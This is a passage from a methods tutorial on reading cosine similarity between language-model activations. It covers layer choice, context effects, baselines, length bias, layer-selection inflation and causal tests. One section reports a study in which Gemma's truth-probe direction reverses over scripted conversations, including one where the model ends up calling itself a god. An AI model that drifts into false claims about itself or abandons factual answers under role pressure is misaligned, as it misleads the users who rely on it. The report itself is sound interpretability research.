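In a further test, the team added a category's average displacement to the final activation. This made other members of the category more likely as next words, including words that hadn't contributed to the average, and made words outside the category less likely. The displacement is therefore relevant to the model's predictions, which also makes it hard to interpret. Two lists of sports share a meaning, "sport", and an expected next word, another sport, and either can make their displacements similar. Comparing the lists with a sentence about sport that leads to an unrelated next word would help separate the two explanations.

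Examples can also make similarities between items more consistent. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models examples of descriptions paired with words, then a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite", whose answer is "moon". Llama 3.1 70B gave the right word 75% of the time with one example and 88% of the time with 24.

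Xu and colleagues found a set of directions that stayed largely the same from the middle layers to the late ones. They measured how similar the activations for different descriptions were along these directions, then repeated this with other sets of examples in the prompt. The patterns of similarity agreed more closely as the number of examples increased, up to about 24. Two prompts with different examples can therefore produce nearly the same relations between concepts once the task is clear. Experiments that changed the activations indicated that the model also uses these directions to find its answer. Xu and colleagues read the activation just before the answer, where the meaning and the expected next token coincide, as they do in the one-word prompt for word sense.

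### How one instruction affects many words

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, tested whether an instruction shifts every word's activation by the same vector. If it did, subtracting the average activation would remove the shift and leave the cosines unchanged. They placed about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt and in prompts that asked for something specific, such as the feelings a word evokes or a typical situation involving it, and measured how each word's activation changed at 25%, 50% and 75% of model depth.

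Each word moved in its own direction and by its own amount, and no single direction accounted for more than about 15% of the variation between these movements. But the spread that Hu and colleagues report implies that a typical movement was about 38 to 50 degrees from the average direction, compared with about 90 degrees for random movements. An instruction therefore shifts words partly together and partly separately, and only the separate part changes the cosines after we subtract the average.

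In the four models reported in detail, words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less, relative to the length of their activations, with correlations of −0.22 to −0.32. Concrete words moved in directions closer to the average than abstract words did, with correlations of −0.21 to −0.41. Both sets of correlations are modest but appeared at all three depths. Changing the instruction may therefore affect similarity scores for abstract words more than for concrete ones. The pattern of movements in one model also predicted movements in another better than chance, so it isn't specific to one network.

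These results are consistent with the word-list study, which found a single direction per category. In that study, the model read several words related to the same concept, whereas Hu and colleagues applied one instruction to words with very different meanings.

### Conversations that reverse a distinction

A few turns of conversation can reverse how activations separate true answers from false ones. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, each answered once with "Yes" and once with "No". They then trained a probe on the activations at those answers to find a direction that separates factual answers from non-factual ones.

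If φ is the probe's score for an answer, the separation over a set of questions is

margin = Σ (φ(factual answer) − φ(non-factual answer))

If a question's factual answer scores 2 and its other answer scores −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores are swapped, it adds −3.

In a first test, the user told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of the real answer. After a few turns, the margin became negative. The probe might have been tracking the answer the model was supposed to give instead of the factual one, since the two are normally the same. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day prompts to the probe's training data, so that its direction had to work in both situations.

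They then used this probe during two conversations written in advance by another system or a person. In one, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it makes claims about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. In both, the margin reversed for questions about the conversation's topic but stayed roughly the same for questions about general facts. The model's own answers changed in a similar way.

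| Questions | Correct without a conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | Not tested |
| Chakras | 78% | Not tested | 0% |

The reversal appeared about a third of the way through the network, as soon as the probe could reliably separate the answers, and remained in later layers, so using a deeper layer would not avoid it. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of the model and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter version.

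Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the activations reflect the role the model is playing rather than a lasting change in what it knows. When a script had two models argue about whether they were conscious, the margin went back and forth as the speaker changed. Clearly fictional stories had much less effect, even when they covered similar topics. But the team tested only a few conversations, and asking a question may itself affect the role. They also didn't establish how the change happens, or whether the direction the probe found after an answer affects what the model does next.

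As with other properties that a probe can read, reversing the sign of an activation's factuality component may barely change its cosine with another activation. Suppose the activations for two answers each have a squared length of 10, and their components along the factuality direction are 1 and −1. This direction contributes 1 × (−1)/10 = −0.1 to their cosine. If the conversation changes only the second answer's factuality component, from −1 to 1, both answers are on the factual side, but the cosine rises by only 0.2.

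## Choosing a layer and a context when reading similarity

To interpret a similarity score, we have to know which texts to compare, which token's activation to use and which layers to examine. These choices depend on the property we are asking about.

### What each question requires

| Question | Pairs to compare | Activation to use | Layers to examine first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it the same word? | The same word in different texts, and different words in matching texts | The last piece of the word | The first third |
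| Does the word have the same sense? | The same word with the same sense, and with different senses | The word in a second copy of the text, if the model is left-to-right | From a fifth to two-thirds of the depth |
| Do the sentences say the same thing? | A paraphrase or translation, and a sentence that reuses the wording | An average over the sentence | A broad middle range, on both sides of half depth |
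| Does the model expect the same continuation? | Unrelated texts with matching next-token probabilities, and paraphrases with different ones | The last token | The last quarter, including the final layer |

The layers in the table are only starting points. Studies disagree about whether sentence meaning peaks or dips halfway through the layers. Word senses were most distinct at the last layer in one Pythia model. Properties tied to particular words can be easiest to detect in very early layers. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) probed GPT-2 and BERT for social bias. In its harder test, probes worked best at layer 1 or 2 in five of eight combinations of model and type of bias, and never at the last layer.

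Reading a different token can also change which layers matter. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, trained probes on 16 models to read properties of a word's spelling, such as its last letter. In the sentence 'The word "cat" appears in this sentence', the word's own tokens carried this information, and about 70% of the signal was already present in the input vectors. When the prompt asked for the last letter, a further signal appeared at the prompt's final token in the second half of the network, and was stronger in larger models.

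Probes at the word itself predicted its length barely more accurately than a baseline that used only the set of letters in the word. At the final token of a prompt with three examples followed by a request for the word's length, probe accuracy was 38 percentage points above that baseline. Someone who examined every layer but only at the word would have missed this length information.

### The same nouns in four contexts

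Schiekiera and colleagues provide the main evidence on how the choice of context affects similarity. They ran more than 17.5 million trials across eight models, using 5,000 common English nouns, and compared the cosines between each model's activations with the similarities implied by that model's answers.

In the forced-choice task, the model saw a noun with 16 others and picked the two most similar or closely related to it. After 313 trials, it had compared the noun with every other noun once. In the free-association task, it saw only the noun and gave five associated words, and the team repeated this 126 times. For both tasks, the team counted the responses to each noun, gave less weight to responses that were common for all nouns, and computed the cosine between the weighted counts for each pair of nouns. Two nouns are similar on this measure if they lead to similar responses.

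The team took each noun's activations from four contexts: 50 sentences from the web, whose activations were averaged, the question "What is the meaning of the word …?", and the instructions for each of the two tasks, without the list of candidates. They then correlated the cosines at each layer with the behavioural similarities for 500,000 pairs of nouns. The table gives the average correlations across all layers and models.

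| Context of the noun | Forced choice | Free association | Depth of best match with forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 sentences | 0.35 | 0.14 | About 72% |
| Question about its meaning | 0.43 | 0.18 | About 30% |
| Forced-choice instructions | 0.46 | 0.20 | About 30% |
| Free-association instructions | 0.46 | 0.20 | About 30% |

The same nouns in the same models seem to have their most meaningful similarities in early or late layers, depending on the surrounding text. The paper's appendix also reports a peak at layer 42 for the averaged sentences, but the average there includes only Gemma 2 9B, the one model with that many layers. The relative depth of 72% is a better guide. Models also differed greatly. Average forced-choice correlations ranged from 0.08 for Qwen2.5 7B with averaged sentences to 0.55 for Gemma 2 9B with the forced-choice instructions.

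The task prompts use the same instructions as the behavioural tasks, but that can't fully explain why they match the behaviour better. The question about meaning was not part of either task, yet it also matched the behaviour better than the averaged sentences did. Similarities from FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, also correlated more strongly with the activations from the prompts (0.21) than with those from averaged sentences (0.15).

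The ranking of contexts also depends on the measure. When Schiekiera and colleagues compared each noun's 200 nearest neighbours in the activations with its 200 nearest in the forced-choice data, the task prompts again did best, with an overlap of about 30%, compared with 4% expected by chance. The question about meaning had the lowest overlap, 26%, although its correlation had been higher than that of the averaged sentences.

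Free association probably did worse because any word was allowed as a response, so even related nouns often shared few responses. The gap was largest for abstract nouns. A low correlation with free association is therefore weak evidence that the activations lack meaning.

### What averaging over contexts keeps and loses

We can write the activation at a word in sentence i as

x_i = g + w + u_i

where g is common to all words at that layer, w belongs to the word in all its contexts, and u_i depends on the sentence. Averaging over n sentences leaves g and w unchanged. If the sentence parts are unrelated, their average has a squared length of only U/n, where U is the squared length of a single one.

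Suppose w has a squared length of 2 and U is 8. After we subtract g, two occurrences of the word in unrelated sentences have an average cosine of 2/10, or 0.2. Two averages over separate sets of 50 sentences have a cosine of 2/(2 + 8/50), or 0.93, because averaging removes most of what each sentence contributed.

Averaging a word's activations over many sentences is useful for checking whether "doctor" and "nurse" are similar words in general, but misleading for checking whether "bank" has the same sense in two sentences. If 40 of 50 sentences use "bank" in the financial sense and 10 use it in the river sense, the average is weighted 80% to 20% and may match none of the actual occurrences. The average also mixes many different predictions of what comes next.

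In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) could largely predict how a token's average activation changes from layer to layer using the input vectors, the model's weights and the average attention each head gives to different tokens. Attention heads departed further from this average behaviour when the model had to rely more on information in the prompt. Averaging a word's activations over ordinary sentences would therefore hide much of what a particular prompt adds, such as the word's place on a newly learned grid.

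Even so, averages can work best for some purposes. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) trained probes on ten models to predict 58 properties of words, such as how common, concrete or pleasant they are. They presented each word alone, in a question about its meaning, and in 50 sentences whose activations they averaged. The averages gave the best predictions, followed by the question and then the word alone. When words were presented alone, the probes' performance peaked more sharply and in later layers. With context, the probes kept 80 to 90% of their best performance through much of the network. Changing the context affected the results about as much as changing the model.

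This seems to conflict with Schiekiera and colleagues' results, where averaged sentences had the lowest correlations. This may be partly because a probe can learn to ignore whatever remains of the 50 sentences in the average, while the cosine includes it. Averaging also suits the properties in the probe study, because they belong to words in general.

Averaging over the tokens of a text raises the baseline more for longer texts. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, show that the expected raw cosine between averages of m and n unrelated activations is roughly

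cos ≈ 1 / √((1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n))

where ρ is the squared length of the varying part divided by that of the common part. If ρ is 1, two unrelated five-token texts have a cosine of 0.83, while two unrelated 50-token texts have a cosine of 0.98. Activations within a real text aren't independent, so the effect should be smaller than the formula suggests. But in Mistral 7B, differences in length were associated with 23% of the variation in cosine between English sentences and their French translations, and 33% for German. The random pairs that we use as a baseline should therefore match the length of the texts under study.

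Text length can also distort automatic layer selection. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026), averaging over tokens led to layer 2 being selected for Yoruba in one model, where the result overlapped almost completely with a measure of length.

### What a fixed prompt adds

In each of the three prompts of Schiekiera and colleagues, the text before the noun is the same for every noun. Their models are left-to-right, so the text after the noun doesn't affect its activation. Any difference between two nouns' activations therefore comes from the nouns themselves, not from the choice of sentences. This may be one reason the prompts gave higher correlations.

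A fixed prompt also makes all the activations more alike, because the inputs share an opening and often a predicted continuation. After "What is the meaning of the word doctor", the model probably predicts a question mark, as it does for almost any other noun. Subtracting the average activation over many nouns removes only what the prompt adds equally to all of them.

A prompt that asks whether a person wears a uniform could still bring "nurse" closer to "soldier" and move both away from "accountant". This similarity would be real but would depend on the question. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compared eight prompts and chose the neutral "This is a …" to limit such effects. Even this prompt isn't entirely neutral, since it suits "nurse" better than "courage".

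Comparing several wordings of an instruction may not reveal the effect of having an instruction at all. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes to separate true statements from false ones under different instructions. The probes' directions were very similar across instructions, even when the wording differed, but mostly had low cosine similarity with those found without an instruction. A study that uses an instruction should therefore also test without one.

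### A procedure

1. State the property in question and the other properties that could produce the same score.
2. Write matched triples that set these properties against each other, and add items that share none of them.
3. Compute the similarities at every layer, including the input and the last layer.
4. Subtract the average activation or a random-pair baseline, separately for each layer, context and kind of pooling.
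5. Choose the layer on one set of items and report the result on another.
6. Repeat the comparison in different contexts.
7. Publish the results for all layers, not only the chosen one.

Suppose we want to know whether "doctor" and "nurse" have similar activations because their meanings are related or because the model predicts the same words after them. We can compare other sentences with "We thanked only the doctor", which a full stop could easily follow. "We thanked both the nurse" ends with a word related in meaning to "doctor", but the likely next word is "and". "We painted only the fence" is also likely to be followed by a full stop, but its meaning is different. "We painted both the fence" differs in both meaning and likely next word.

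Before using these sentences, we would check that the model's next-token probabilities match or differ as intended. We take the activation from the last token. The table gives invented cosines with the anchor, after subtracting the average activation at each layer.

| Relative depth | "We thanked only the nurse" | "We thanked both the nurse" | "We painted only the fence" | "We painted both the fence" |
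|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.06 |

The sentence with "only the nurse" is related in meaning to the anchor and has the same continuation. Its score rises with depth, but the other columns show that related meaning has its largest effect around half depth and that the high score near the end comes mainly from the shared continuation. Without those columns, the rise might suggest that the model represents the two professions as more and more alike.

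The items with "both the nurse" and "only the fence" each repeat three of the anchor's words, so neither has an advantage in shared wording. But "thanked" might raise the score more than "only" does, or the reverse, so we would need several hundred sets like this one, built from other pairs such as "violin" and "cello" or "bus" and "train". We also can't tell from these sentences which part of the meaning matters. To test that, we could compare "teacher", which is a profession like "doctor", with "hospital", which belongs to the same topic as "doctor" but isn't a person.

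### Choosing what to subtract

In *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), unrelated questions had an average cosine above 0.90 in several Qwen models. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* estimates the baseline at each layer from 10,000 random pairs and also reports a simpler measure:

mean-norm ratio = length of the average activation / average length of the activations

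The ratio is 1 if the activations are identical and close to 0 if they point evenly in all directions. If the activations have the same length, the average cosine over random pairs is about the square of this ratio, so a ratio of 0.9 gives a baseline of about 0.81.

Subtracting the average activation can remove this common component almost completely. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) clustered activations from the middle of Pythia 160M, and the subtraction lowered the average cosine between cluster centres from 0.362 to 0.002. Schiekiera and colleagues used five other measures of word similarity to predict the cosines between activations. Their predictions explained 59% of the variation with the subtraction and 50% without it. If a few very large numbers still dominate the cosine, standardizing each position in the vector can help.

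The average has to come from a large and varied collection of activations. If we use only the activations for "doctor" and "nurse", subtracting their average leaves two opposite vectors with a cosine of −1, however similar the words are. If we use 20 medical professions, their average cosine afterwards is about −0.05, because the subtraction removes everything medical they share. That is appropriate for asking which medical professions are most alike, but not for asking whether "doctor" is closer to "nurse" than to "fence".

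### Choosing the layer before seeing the result

If we test all layers and report the best one, luck will inflate the result. Suppose related meaning and shared continuation affect the cosine equally at every layer of a 32-layer model, so the "nurse" item should win half the time. With 100 triples, the share of wins at a single layer typically differs from 50% by about five percentage points. If the layers' errors were independent, the best of 32 would show about 60% on average. If we also tried four prompts and two kinds of pooling at each layer, the best of the 256 combinations would show about 64%.

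Neighbouring layers share much of their running sum, so their errors are similar and the real inflation is usually smaller. Acharya and colleagues measured it for their probes by choosing the layer on one part of the data and testing it on another. Reporting the best layer instead would have raised the reported accuracy by 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on the task. They tested 12 layers with 800 examples per task, so the inflation could be larger in studies with fewer examples.

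The set used to choose a layer and the set used to report the result must not contain the same words. If "doctor" and "nurse" appear in both, even with different verbs, a layer that happens to suit this pair will look good in both. As an invented example, suppose we write triples for 400 word pairs and divide the pairs in half. In the first half, the "nurse" item and its equivalents win most often at layer 14, in 84% of triples. In the second half, they win in 79% of triples at the same layer. We would report 79%, because layer 14 was chosen on the first half.

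A stricter approach is to choose the layer on different material from the test material. *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* (2026) looks for signs of false answers. It chooses the layer using five collections of questions, then keeps it fixed when testing on a sixth. *Concept Direction Reliability* instead splits its topics 20 times to check whether the conclusion depends on which topics are used to choose the layer. The paper notes that this isn't the same as repeating the study on new data.

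Publishing the curve across all layers lets readers judge whether the chosen layer is typical. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (2026) fixed layer 19 of a Qwen model before the final tests, and the curve was high from about layer 16 to layer 23. A single high point between two low ones would be much less convincing.

The report also has to define its layer numbers exactly. According to a reply to *I analyzed hidden-state dynamics across 7 open-weight LLMs*, a post on the Hugging Face forum, some software counts the input vectors as layer 0, so the same number can refer to different layers. Some models also rescale the last layer's activations before returning them.

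### When two properties can't be separated

Some positions don't allow a matched triple. For example, the model probably predicts "hospital" after both "A doctor works in a" and "A nurse works in a" because of what "doctor" and "nurse" mean. Suppose the last-token activations for these two sentences have a cosine of 0.80 late in the network, while the activation for "A teacher works in a" has a cosine of only 0.45 with the first. This result could be due to the workplace that doctors and nurses share or to the model predicting the same next word.

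To separate the explanations, we would need a sentence that refers to the same workplace at this position but leads to a different next word. No such sentence exists here, because the workplace is the next word. More pairs of professions would have the same problem.

We could instead compare the activations at "doctor" and "nurse", before the model has to name the workplace, using sentences such as those about thanking. This would show what the activations at the two professions have in common, but it wouldn't explain why the activations at "a" are similar. At "a", we can only report that the two sentences share a workplace or the word for it.

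### Why similarity doesn't show use

Even a well-controlled result shows only that a shared property makes activations similar, not that the model uses the property to produce its output. Schiekiera and colleagues describe their results as correlational for this reason. To show that the model uses the property, an experimenter has to change the activation and observe the effect on the output, and the result may apply only to the context tested.

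Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied four models and 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust. At a given activation, they calculated the direction in which a small change would best promote the words associated with a concept. They compared these directions for the same concept in different contexts. The directions were almost perpendicular in early layers. They became more similar in later layers, but in most of the models their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2.

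A cosine of 0.2 is still well above chance, since two random directions in a space of about 4,000 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. The directions have something in common, but not enough to be interchangeable. Shafran and Geva tested this by applying the direction from one context in another. In early layers, it targeted the concept's words less than 10% as well as that context's own direction did, and in later layers at most 40% as well.

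The position of the change matters too. For the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", the team estimated the effect of adding a direction for "green" at different tokens. The output was more than three times as sensitive to changes at the last token as at earlier ones. But adding the direction at the word "green", seven tokens before the last, had 3.2 times as large an effect on the probability of answering "green" as adding it at the last token, because the direction was much better aligned there with changes that promote that answer.

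A direction that detects a concept well can have little influence on the output. Ordinary probes detected the concepts with a median accuracy of 93.8%. When Shafran and Geva restricted the probes to directions with a strong effect on the output, accuracy fell only to 90.4%. Adding the restricted probes' directions to the activations worked better than adding the ordinary probes' directions for getting the models to express the concepts fluently, with median improvements of 17 to 118% depending on the model.

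The activations for "doctor" and "nurse" could be similar because of a shared medical component that has little effect on what the model writes next. To test this, we could replace that component at "doctor" with the corresponding component from "fence" and measure how the probabilities of medical words change, immediately and later in the text. We would compare the result with random changes of the same size and repeat the test in each context where we measured the similarity.
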